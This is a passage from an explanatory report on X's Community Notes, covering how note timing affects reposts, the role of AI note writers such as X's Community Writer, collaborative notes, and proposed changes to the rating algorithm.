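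Most of the other studies count reposts, but a note that nearly halves reposting reduces later views by only 13.5%, because people also see a post when they follow its author or when X recommends it. The total reduction in views is about half the total reduction in reposts. However, the million views with the note showing count as "spread" in these figures, even though those readers could see the correction.

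Renault and colleagues estimate that notes reduce total reposts by 16% to 21%. They found that notes took about 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a typical post has had nearly 80% of its reposts. Halving the remaining reposts would reduce the total by only about 10%. They attribute their higher estimate to highly visible posts getting notes sooner.

The same pattern appears in the estimates by Chuai and colleagues. Their 14.9% is an average across posts, so a post with 50 reposts counts as much as one with 50,000. Posts with notes got 1,792 reposts on average and would have had 2,222 without them, a 19% reduction. The 19% is comparable to the 11.6% in the synthetic-control study, but that study covers months when notes had a weaker effect, and half of its notes took more than 23 hours to appear.

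An earlier study by Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared posts from before and after Twitter made notes public, first in the United States and then worldwide. They found no evidence that the change reduced reposts or likes on misleading posts. Their data end in April 2023.

This result is compatible with the others. In the first two months after the US launch, a note reduced later reposts by about 25%. If a quarter of a post's spread was still to come when its note appeared, the total reduction would have been about 6%, and only for posts that got a note. A before-and-after comparison can easily miss an effect of that size, because the posts themselves also change. After the worldwide launch, for instance, engagement fell for all posts that contributors had written notes on, misleading or not.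 The fall disappeared when Chuai and colleagues looked only at authors who had received notes before and after the launch.

More spread goes uncorrected because no note is ever displayed than because notes arrive late. The posts in the preprint had 432 million reposts, and 367 million of these (85%) were of posts that never got a displayed note. Multiplying 430 prevented reposts per post by the 36,082 posts with notes gives about 15.5 million prevented reposts, or 3.5% of the reposts that all these posts would otherwise have had. Some of the posts without notes were accurate, so the share of misleading spread that notes prevented could be higher. But even if every displayed note had appeared instantly, it would not have reduced the 367 million reposts of posts without one.

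### An illustration of what an hour is worth

To see how the total effect depends on timing, suppose that a post's reposts decay exponentially with a half-life of 6.25 hours. The share still to come after *t* hours is then $2^{-t/6.25}$. If a note cuts later reposts by 61.2% whenever it appears, the formula gives:

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 55% |
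| 6 hours | 51% | 31% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 8% |
| 27 hours | 5% | 3% |
| 48 hours | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they're close to some estimates from real data. The formula gives 49% for a note shown at two hours, while Chuai and colleagues get 52.3% when they simulate showing every note at that point. It gives 8% for a note at the median delay, and the median reduction in their data is 10.1%.

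The illustration understates how much late notes can do, because people keep reposting real posts for longer. With a half-life of 5 hours, exponential decay would leave 11% of reposts still to come at 16 hours, but Renault and colleagues found 20%. The weaker effect of late notes offsets only part of this difference.

The table also shows why the average delay is a poor guide to how much spread notes prevent. If half of all notes take 6 hours and the other half take 48, the mean delay is 27 hours. A note that took 27 hours would prevent 3% of a post's reposts. But the 6-hour notes prevent 31% and the 48-hour notes prevent 0.3%, for an average of 16%, nearly all of which comes from the 6-hour notes.

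With the real mean delay of 62.9 hours, the formula would give a reduction of less than 0.1%, while Chuai and colleagues estimate 14.9%. The slowest notes raise the mean but make little difference to spread, because a note that takes a week prevents about as little spread as one that takes three days.

A program can therefore cut its average delay a great deal while preventing few additional reposts. In the example, getting the slow notes out in 24 hours instead of 48 would cut the mean delay by 12 hours and prevent another 4% of reposts on those posts. Getting the fast notes out in 3 hours instead of 6 would cut the mean by only 1.5 hours but prevent another 12% of reposts on the posts they correct. A more useful measure would be the share of notes that appear within the first few hours, ideally weighted by how widely each post is spreading.

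### What late notes still do

In the simulation by Chuai and colleagues, notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post no longer produced a statistically significant reduction in total reposts. These late notes may still be useful, because notes have other effects, some of which depend less on speed.

The best-documented effect of displaying a note is that authors delete their posts more often. Renault and colleagues found that authors had deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display, compared with 8.6% of posts whose notes scored just below it. Since the notes in both groups are of nearly the same quality, the difference is probably due to the display itself.

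The researchers describe this as an 80% increase in the probability of deletion. Chuai and colleagues, who also compare posts on either side of the threshold, find that the odds rise by 94.3%. The two results are closer than they look, because the earlier study's percentages amount to a 99% increase in the odds. Chuai and colleagues also checked whether posts with notes were more likely to disappear because X had suspended the account or the author had made it private, and found no jump at the threshold.

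University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a lower figure from another study, in which posts with public notes were 32% more likely to be deleted and faster notes led to faster deletion. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) attributes such deletions to reputational pressure on authors. This would explain why a note can still lead to a deletion when the post has almost stopped spreading, since anyone who visits the author's profile can still see the correction next to their name.

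X's data show whether a post was deleted but not when, so it is unclear how much spread these deletions prevent, though it can't be much. Judging by the percentages near the threshold, a note leads to the deletion of about 7 in every 100 posts. Even if all seven authors deleted their posts as soon as the note appeared, with a quarter of the reposts still to come, the total reduction across all 100 posts would grow by less than one percentage point. Deletion mainly matters for people who would have found the post later through a search or a link, but more than 80% of authors leave the post up.

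Late notes also inform people who see the post after the note appears. In the synthetic-control study, the average post received about a million views after its note was attached. In Twitter's pilot surveys, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post's claim.

X reuses notes about an image or video on later posts with the same media, so a note that came too late for one post may still be early for a later one.

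People who reposted a false claim before its note appeared are harder to reach. An alert about the note would bring them the correction, but none of these studies measures the effect of such alerts.

Notes might also deter people from posting false claims, and a note that arrives a day late could do that about as well as a fast one. There is little evidence on this for Community Notes. The nearest evidence is from Facebook. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* compares stories that the news agency AFP fact-checked between December 2021 and June 2023 with similar stories that it considered but did not check, and finds that fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation. But professional fact-checkers wrote those checks, and Facebook has also made posts that fail a check less visible, so posting a false claim was riskier there than it is on X.

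### Which posts the estimates cover

All of these estimates come from notes that reached helpful status, and the posts they appeared on differ from the other posts that contributors write notes about. In the preprint, 25.0% of posts with displayed notes were about politics, compared with 33.1% of the others. Posts with displayed notes also came from accounts with fewer followers, an average of 1.5 million compared with 2.5 million.

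Notes have less effect on the kinds of posts that are less likely to get one. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note reduces later reposts by 57.8% for political posts and 63.6% for other posts, and by 55.8% for accounts with many followers and 69.2% for accounts with few. The journal version adds that the reduction is smaller among people who have interacted with the author before (58.6%) than among strangers (68.2%). If X displayed many more notes on posts by prominent politicians, the average reduction would probably fall, though it might well stay above 50%.

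The comparison at the display threshold is the most useful guide to what would happen if X relaxed its standard slightly, because it covers notes that only just passed. Renault and colleagues found that even these notes reduced later reposts by 49%. The sample is small (575 posts with a visible note and 711 without), and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of notes that score far below the threshold. Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher helpfulness scores have a larger effect.

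The estimates by timing need more caution, because early notes may go to claims that are easier to refute, and readers may accept those corrections more readily. If so, the drop from 68.0% for early notes to 46.1% for late ones partly reflects the kind of claim, and showing the same late note 12 hours earlier would not raise its effect all the way to 68%. The note would still appear before more of the reposts, which accounts for most of the gain from speed. In the illustration, 33% of reposts are still to come at 10 hours and 9% at 22 hours, so the earlier note would prevent more than three times as many reposts even if its effect on later reposts stayed at 46%.

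## Faster writing: note requests, AI writers and collaborative notes

Readers often object to a misleading post hours before anyone writes a note on it. X now passes some of these objections to AI writers, which can research a post and draft a note in minutes. This has shortened the writing delay on many posts. The rating delay has changed much less, because only people can rate notes.

### How a post reaches an AI writer

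Users can ask for a note with the "Request a Community Note" button and can suggest a source. X also counts less direct signals, such as the reply "@grok is this true?", which asks X's chatbot Grok to check a post. Researchers counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok with a fact-checking request between March and September 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

X sorts the posts into four feeds, which developers' programs can read through a public interface. Miller and colleagues measured the feeds in June 2026. They work on Community Notes, so all the figures from their paper are the company's own.

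| Feed | Signal needed | Posts per day | Age on arrival, fastest tenth | Age on arrival, median | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | several requests | 428 | up to 125 min | 604 min | 24.3% |
| Large | several requests | 2,308 | up to 78 min | 597 min | 52.5% |
| XL | one request | 6,489 | up to 52 min | 529 min | 70.3% |
| XXL | one indirect signal | 24,389 | up to 9 min | 185 min | 73.4% |

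X also considers whether a user's earlier requests led to helpful notes, and presumably uses this to separate the Small feed from the Large one. Posts start in the XXL feed and move into smaller feeds as more people ask for a note.

An AI writer that uses only the Small feed gets posts that many people want corrected, but half of them are more than ten hours old. In the XXL feed, half of the posts arrive within about three hours, but fewer of them deserve a note. If we assume that a post deserves a note when it has a helpful human one, the writer has to search 57 times as many posts in the XXL feed to find three times as many that deserve a note. A post in the Small feed is therefore about 19 times as likely to deserve one.

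The XXL feed has almost four times as many posts as the XL feed but adds only three percentage points of coverage, so its main benefit is an earlier start. The medians probably overstate this benefit. Most posts in the XXL feed never reach a smaller one, so the medians don't show that the same post arrives seven hours sooner.

X restricts which AI writers can use the larger feeds and how many notes they can write. A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 test notes. Its daily limit then depends mainly on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its not helpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An AI writer with the same hit rate as human notes, about 1.4%, could write only five a day. To use the XXL feed, a writer also needs at least 100 more helpful notes than not helpful ones over the past 90 days.

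Only 32 of the 65 accounts run by outside developers that began the test went on to submit a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote their paper.

### How the Community Writer produces a note

The largest AI writer is X's own, the Community Writer. It uses the same public interface as outside developers and has to meet the same limits. In June 2026 it worked in five steps:

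1. It chooses posts. A model trained on past notes estimates whether a post will get a helpful note, based on its content, its author's history and how people are engaging with it. In the XXL feed, the model discards 83% of posts. This also loses some good candidates, and coverage of posts with a helpful human note falls from 73.4% to 55.8%.
2. It drafts notes. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and one of them has had extra training on Community Notes data. Each can write up to three drafts, or decline if the post needs no note or there are no good sources. Another model then picks the best draft from each version.
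3. It filters the drafts. One filter predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with recent notes that failed. A third checks screenshots of the cited sources against any image or video in the post.
4. It submits what is left. If drafts from both versions pass, it submits the one from the specially trained version, and on a random 10% of posts it can submit the other as well.
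5. It revises. If a note has not become helpful after one hour, and again after three, the Community Writer drafts a new version and submits it if it is different enough. It also deletes notes that their first few ratings suggest will fail.

Independent writers use similar steps on a smaller scale. *World's First AI Community Note* (Nathan Young, 2025) describes an AI writer that used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to draft a note, then opened the cited page to confirm that it supported the claim, because language models often invent links. Young later added stricter filters because too many notes were mediocre or bad.

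Readers never see most of the notes that the Community Writer drafts. Over 28 days, the XXL feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. It got a note rated helpful on 946, or about one in every 720 posts in the feed.

The XXL feed accounted for about a quarter of the posts on which the Community Writer got a helpful note. About 70% came from the three slower feeds, and less than 4% from retries and revisions. The median post in the slower feeds was roughly nine to ten hours old when it arrived. The posts that got helpful notes may have been younger than that, but for much of its output the Community Writer still depends on users to notice a post and request a note.

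### Half of the notes that readers see

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, which received 55% of all views of helpful notes. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. We calculate from these shares that the Community Writer used about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as other writers did. Deleting weak notes early accounts for part of this difference.

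On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else had proposed a note, the Community Writer had submitted its note first 60% of the time, not counting notes it wrote and then deleted. This figure is based on submission times, so we can't tell from it whose note readers saw first.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, including those by AI writers, rose 86% from the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, to September 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the program or to X could account for some of the growth.

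They describe AI notes as adding to human ones, but their figures suggest that AI notes also replaced some human notes. For every 100 daily helpful notes before the launch, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone else wrote about 89, so human writers produced at least 11% fewer than before. The calculation is rough because it applies a share from June to a total from September.

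If AI notes are replacing human notes, the shift probably began recently. Spence Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study for the free-market think tank R Street, found that the number of human notes held roughly steady from September 2025 to March 2026, while the AI share of all notes rose from 0.2% to 12.7%.

In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. That is a reasonable use of volunteers' time, but it also means some of these posts would have got a human note later without the AI one.

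It took time to establish who was behind the AI notes. In November 2025, Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that a single AI writer had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, which described the people controlling them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

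That description was mostly wrong. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, built her own AI writer and described it in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in October 2026. She found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. This fits Miller and colleagues' statement that the Community Writer operates through multiple accounts. Contributors still decide which notes appear, but about half of the supply of notes now depends on one company's software and priorities.

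### Do AI notes get a verdict sooner?

The best independent evidence on this comes from R Street, which used X's public data on 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, the median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both are close to the 6.2 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found for helpful notes before there were AI writers.

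R Street also reports that the monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours to around 5 over the seven months. Some of this drop may be an artifact, because the data end on March 23, 2026, when the slowest of the latest notes had no verdict yet. If the improvement is real, AI notes being easier to judge doesn't fully explain it, because human notes got faster too.

These figures cover only the rating delay. They would be the same if AI writers submitted notes six hours sooner, so they don't show whether the total delay has fallen.

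R Street also found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AI writers get posts that users have already flagged and can write only notes that call a post misleading. But leaving out the roughly 18% of human notes that argue a post is fine would raise the human rate to 10.8% at most.

The choice of posts seems to matter more, judging by a field experiment in which AI and people wrote notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts.

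On these posts, the human notes did better:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Median time from submission to helpful status | 7.38 h | 5.90 h |

The difference in time falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Human notes on these posts succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street's data comes from the posts the AI writers worked on.

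The AI notes in Li and Bakker's experiment were written late because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, which tends to lower a note's score.

The gap nearly disappears among AI and human notes submitted within an hour of each other on the same post. In this group, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes became helpful. The AI notes took a median of 4.61 hours and the human notes 5.55, again not a significant difference. Because the notes are on the same posts, the difficulty of the claim can't explain why the gap closes. This supports the idea that lateness itself makes notes fail, although the sample has only 405 notes, and posts that attract two notes within an hour are probably unusually visible.

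Raters rated AI notes helpful more often than human notes. Among politically neutral raters, an average of 90% of the ratings on an AI note were "helpful", compared with 77% for a human note. The figures were 80% and 68% among left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. Raters also said more often that AI notes had good sources and neutral language.

This advantage is smaller when the same people judge both notes. When one person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18. I think raters find AI notes at least as acceptable as human ones, but not so much better that they would approve them noticeably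 faster.

By June 2026 the Community Writer was usually first. If lateness costs a note its ratings, that disadvantage now often falls on human writers.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X began testing a format in which contributors improve an AI draft together. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* welcomed it as a way to get notes onto posts faster. So far these notes have been slower than other notes, and far fewer of them succeed.

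The process starts when a contributor with a good record of writing notes flags a post. Grok reads the post, the replies and any existing notes, and writes a draft. Automated checks reject drafts that are spam, not in English or probably inaccurate, and Grok can try up to ten times. Contributors then rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. If the suggestions are good enough or the story has changed, Grok writes a new version, which the system treats as a new note that needs its own ratings.

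*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026 (19,146 versions on 10,600 posts) and compared them with other notes from the same period.

| | Collaborative | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became helpful | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Mean number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

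The 1.8% may count every version separately. If it does, the share of posts that got a helpful collaborative note could be higher, but with an average of 1.8 versions per post, it would be at most about 3.3%.

The number of raters explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half of the ten ratings it would generally need to reach a verdict. Collaborative notes that did reach one also took longer than other notes, counting from the first version.

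Revision adds to the problem. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes with more revisions improved more. But only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. Each revision therefore uses up ratings that could have gone toward a verdict. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

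On 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. Few people may see these posts, or their claims may be hard to check, and an ordinary note might have done just as badly. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that collaboration makes notes worse. The format seems to add a little coverage on posts that would otherwise have no note, without making corrections faster.

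### How much faster writing can achieve

The earlier illustration, with its half-life of 6.25 hours, can show how much the wait for raters limits the gain from faster writing if we assume the AI writer submits its note as soon as the post arrives in its feed.

| Note submitted after | Rating delay | Reposts still to come | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 minutes (Small feed, median) | 6 hours | 17% | 10% |
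| 185 minutes (XXL feed, median) | 6 hours | 37% | 22% |
| 9 minutes (XXL feed, fastest tenth) | 6 hours | 51% | 31% |
| 185 minutes | 3 hours | 51% | 31% |
| 9 minutes | 3 hours | 71% | 43% |

In this example, cutting the writing delay from ten hours to three more than doubles the note's effect. After that, removing almost all of the remaining writing delay helps about as much as halving the rating delay. With a six-hour rating delay, faster writing can't raise the reduction much above 31%.

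More raters would help some notes, but R Street's counts suggest that a filter holds back many others. About 22,500 of the AI notes in its data still had the status Needs More Ratings. R Street classifies only 7,040 of these as short of ratings. It attributes the rest to the filter, which applies to notes whose support comes mainly from one side.

R Street estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes would become helpful if enough people rated them. This is probably much too high, because it assumes that these notes would succeed as often as AI notes that already have a verdict (about 88%), and many notes collect plenty of ratings without ever getting a verdict. In Li and Bakker's experiment, only 29% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings became helpful. R Street's filter category might exclude some of the notes that failed there, so the true rate could be between 29% and 88%.

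AI writers can also waste raters' time. In R Street's data, "note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes, and raters selected it in half of their "not helpful" ratings. Some of these notes corrected jokes. R Street estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on ratings that ended in this complaint. Other AI notes were wrong. Columbia Journalism Review found some that described Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, though raters kept them from appearing. Human raters are there to catch such errors, but doing so takes their attention away from good notes.

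How quickly an AI writer can produce a note on breaking news still depends on people. DiResta built her AI writer to correct rumors about the 2026 midterm elections, and she approves each note before it goes out for rating. Many state and local government websites block automated programs, and election officials often post their explanations on social media, where her program can't always read them. The program then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. If something has only just happened, there may be no explanation to find until someone has investigated.

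Her notes also struggled to win agreement. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, contributors and AI writers proposed more than a hundred notes on popular posts about it. Hers received five ratings, and when she checked, only about 2% of the notes had reached helpful status. Since a low success rate reduces the number of notes an AI writer can submit, she began adding notes on uncontroversial health questions, such as the causes of body odor. X's limits therefore give AI writers a reason to avoid divisive claims, where notes are slowest to succeed.

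Even a large supply of notes and ratings may not be enough to get a note displayed. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot of an Associated Press results page, taken in the 60 seconds between two parts of the same update. Across both parts, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. One post got 4.6 million views. People and AI writers submitted more than 50 notes, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). The notes had enough ratings, but raters on the two sides did not agree, and X displayed none of the notes.

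## Faster verdicts and what they cost in accuracy

X could shorten the rating delay overnight by deciding on fewer ratings or by accepting weaker agreement between the two sides. Whether notes would then become less accurate depends on what accuracy means. Researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Stability: the early verdict matches the one the note would get once all its ratings are in.
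- Factual accuracy: the claims in the note are true.
- Cross-viewpoint support: people who usually disagree both find the note helpful.

A note can have one of these without the others. Most of the notes on the Los Angeles vote count were accurate but never won support from both sides. A false note that offends nobody could win that support and keep it. Nearly all the research on faster verdicts measures stability, because anyone can calculate it from X's public ratings, while measuring factual accuracy requires someone to check each note.

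### What a few ratings can show

Suppose each rater has a 0.7 probability of rating a good note helpful and a 0.5 probability of rating a weak note helpful, and that X displays a note if at least 60% of its ratings are helpful. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that each kind of note appears. The last column assumes that one in four proposed notes is good.

| Ratings | Good notes shown | Weak notes shown | Share of displayed notes that are good |
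|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| 10 | 85% | 38% | 43% |
| 25 | 90% | 21% | 59% |
| 50 | 95% | 10% | 76% |

Extra ratings mainly keep weak notes from appearing. Between 5 and 50 ratings, the share of good notes that appear rises by 11 percentage points, while the share of weak notes that appear falls by 40. When most proposed notes are weak, deciding early publishes many of them, even though it also publishes most of the good ones.

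A stricter rule can keep weak notes out early, but it also hides good ones. If X required eight helpful ratings out of the first ten, only 5% of weak notes and 38% of good ones would appear. Twitter's team accepted a similar tradeoff when they designed the scoring to leave good notes hidden rather than risk showing bad ones.

This example ignores raters' viewpoints, so it understates how many ratings a bridging-based system needs. In the earlier illustration with two camps, a note that everyone liked needed at least two of its first ten ratings to come from the smaller camp. If half of the raters who come across the note belong to that camp, the first ten ratings will almost always meet this requirement. The chance falls to 62% if the camp supplies a fifth of the raters, and to 26% if it supplies a tenth. Notes that don't meet the requirement have to wait for more ratings, even though nobody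 dislikes them.

The algorithm also has to work out which camp each rater belongs to. It starts by treating raters with short histories as neutral, because the penalty in the scoring formula pulls uncertain viewpoint factors toward zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that this gives such raters a lot of influence. A partisan with few past ratings looks like a neutral rater, whose approval counts most toward a note's intercept. A few misplaced raters hardly matter when a note has hundreds of ratings, but they can decide the outcome when it has only ten.

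### Deciding the clear cases first

Requiring the same number of ratings for every note wastes effort on the easy ones. A sequential test checks after each rating and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

In the example, a helpful rating is 1.4 times as likely if the note is good as if it is weak (0.7 divided by 0.5), and an unhelpful rating is 0.6 times as likely (0.3 divided by 0.5). The test keeps a running product, multiplying it by 1.4 for each helpful rating and by 0.6 for each unhelpful one. It displays the note if the product reaches 9.5, rejects it if the product falls to 1/18, and otherwise waits for another rating. With these limits, the test rejects about 5% of good notes and displays about 10% of weak ones, which is close to the error rates of the 50-rating rule.

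Seven helpful ratings in a row are enough to display a note, and six unhelpful ones are enough to reject it. On average, the test needs 25 to 30 ratings for a good or weak note, roughly half as many as the fixed rule. It saves less time on borderline notes. A note that 60% of raters rate as helpful takes about 40 ratings on average, and some take far longer.

The saving depends on a stricter standard at the start. The test requires nine helpful ratings out of the first ten to display a note, but only 33 out of fifty. A system that applied the 60% rule after every rating, starting with the tenth, would display at least 38% of weak notes at some point, because that many pass the first check. Each later check gives the rest another chance to pass by luck. X faces this risk because it recalculates scores many times and displays a note when it crosses the threshold, though its holding period helps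 counter it.

X's own AI writer goes further and decides early which of its notes to withdraw, using a component that Miller and colleagues call the Deletion Model. The model groups the ratings on a note by whether the rater's viewpoint factor is positive, neutral or negative. For each group, it uses the number of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, along with the reasons raters ticked. It then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that the note will become helpful.

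The Community Writer checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. From the fifth rating on, it deletes a note if a model predicts a low enough chance of success. With only three or four ratings, it deletes the note only if the model is highly confident. Miller and colleagues trained the model on past notes, using snapshots taken as each note collected its first 30 ratings. They report that its predictions improve as ratings accumulate.

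This is a sequential test that can only end in rejection. When the Community Writer wrongly deletes a note, readers lose a good note and the Community Writer loses part of its daily quota, but no unsuitable note appears. The same method would be riskier if X used it to display notes after three ratings. A deleted note also stops collecting ratings, so nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded. The model's accuracy is therefore easier to measure on old notes than on the ones it deletes.

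The Deletion Model is designed for stability, since it predicts the status a note would eventually get. It would keep a false note that raters were going to approve, and it might delete a true note that they were going to leave unresolved. The same applies to the filters that predict raters' reactions before the Community Writer submits a note. X uses all these predictions to hold notes back, not to display them.

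### Getting more from each rating

Goyal and colleagues try to speed up verdicts by changing the scoring formula. The standard model adjusts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives every rater the same influence on a note's intercept. But some people respond strongly to the quality of a note, while others approve everything or rate almost at random. If the algorithm could tell them apart, it would need fewer ratings.

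Their version adds one number per rater, the quality sensitivity $\rho_u$. In the notation of the scoring formula given earlier, the predicted rating becomes

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The standard model is the special case in which $\rho_u$ is 1 for everyone. Let $d_{un}$ be what remains of a rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. If the viewpoint factors are held fixed, the note intercept is then a weighted average of these remainders:

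$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u\, d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2 + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small penalty. A rater with a sensitivity of zero has no influence on the intercept. The algorithm estimates sensitivity from the rater's whole history by checking how closely the remainders follow the intercepts of the notes that person rated. Newcomers start at 1, so they have normal influence until their ratings justify a change.

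A simpler approach would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. Goyal and colleagues explain that this backfires because the most predictable raters include people who always vote with their side and people who always vote "helpful". In their data, these weights rose sharply with the extremity of a rater's viewpoint. Quality sensitivity, by contrast, is almost unrelated to extremity, with a rank correlation of −0.075.

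The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings from May to October 2024, covering 365,431 notes on political posts. Sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait, at least in people who rate a lot. When the researchers split each person's ratings at random into two halves and estimated sensitivity from each half, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. It was only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings, so the method's estimates for occasional raters are unreliable.

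To measure how fast the scores settle, the researchers took notes from October 2024 that eventually received at least 200 ratings. They estimated each note's intercept from its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 ratings and compared the result with the intercept from a model trained on later data. They repeated this with random samples of each note's ratings. They report squared errors on standardized scores, which convert directly into correlations between the early and the later score (one minus half the error):

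| Ratings used | First to arrive, standard model | First to arrive, new model | Random sample, standard model | Random sample, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A note needs about ten ratings before it can earn helpful status, but a score based on the first ten has a correlation of only 0.49 with the later score. A note's score can therefore still change considerably after that point. X's production system also filters raters and runs further models, so its early scores may correlate better with later ones.

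The first ratings are also less informative than the same number chosen at random. In the standard model, the first 80 predict the later score about as well as 40 random ones. This may be partly because early raters are unrepresentative, as they would be if most of them follow the post's author. It may also be partly because the later score depends heavily on later ratings, which only the random sample includes.

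With random samples, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same error. With ratings in the order they arrive, the reduction also seems to be a quarter to a third. If ratings arrived at a steady pace and nothing else delayed a note, 27% fewer ratings would cut a six-hour rating delay to about 4.4 hours. In the earlier illustration with a half-life of 6.25 hours, a note written 185 minutes after the post would then reduce total reposts by 27% instead of 22%. The real gain would be smaller for notes waiting for raters from the other camp.

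For these results, Goyal and colleagues measure stability by comparing each model's estimates with its own later ones, so a model that settled quickly on the wrong score would do well. They acknowledge this and add a test on artificial data, in which they know the true quality of every note. When 30% of the raters were bad, the new model's error was 0.143, against 0.194 for the standard model. With no bad raters, the errors were 0.101 and 0.107. But the test favors the new model because they built the artificial raters to match its main assumption, giving good raters a sensitivity of 1 and bad ones a sensitivity of 0.

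Manipulation is another reason to be careful about reaching verdicts on fewer ratings. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters with party-line, random or always-helpful votes. The new model gave the manipulated raters an average sensitivity of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for the honest ones. In another experiment, 100 groups of raters, each drawn from one side, rated the other side's well-rated notes unhelpful. Under the new model, these attacks moved the notes' scores 8% less with 10 attackers per group, 39% less with 40, and 31% less with 80.

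The new model therefore weakens such attacks without stopping them. It also creates a new weakness, because an attacker could rate honestly for months to gain influence and then use it on a few notes. Experts could also lose influence. If a specialist notices a flaw that everyone else misses, the model counts the disagreement against the specialist until other raters agree.

### A few raters with a lot of influence

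Early verdicts depend more on each individual rater, and some people rate far more than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to December 2025. Around 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. In a subset of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the most active tenth of raters were also the most polarized. Raters returned to the same authors more often than chance would predict.

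The researchers then ran X's published scoring code without the most active people. Removing just ten of them took helpful status from 4,587 of 152,565 notes, or 3%. Another 7,768 notes lost their not helpful status. When the researchers removed the top 10,000, the overlap between the old and new sets of not helpful notes fell to 69%. (That is about 0.8% of all raters. The paper gives a figure a hundred times smaller, probably because of a misplaced percent sign.)

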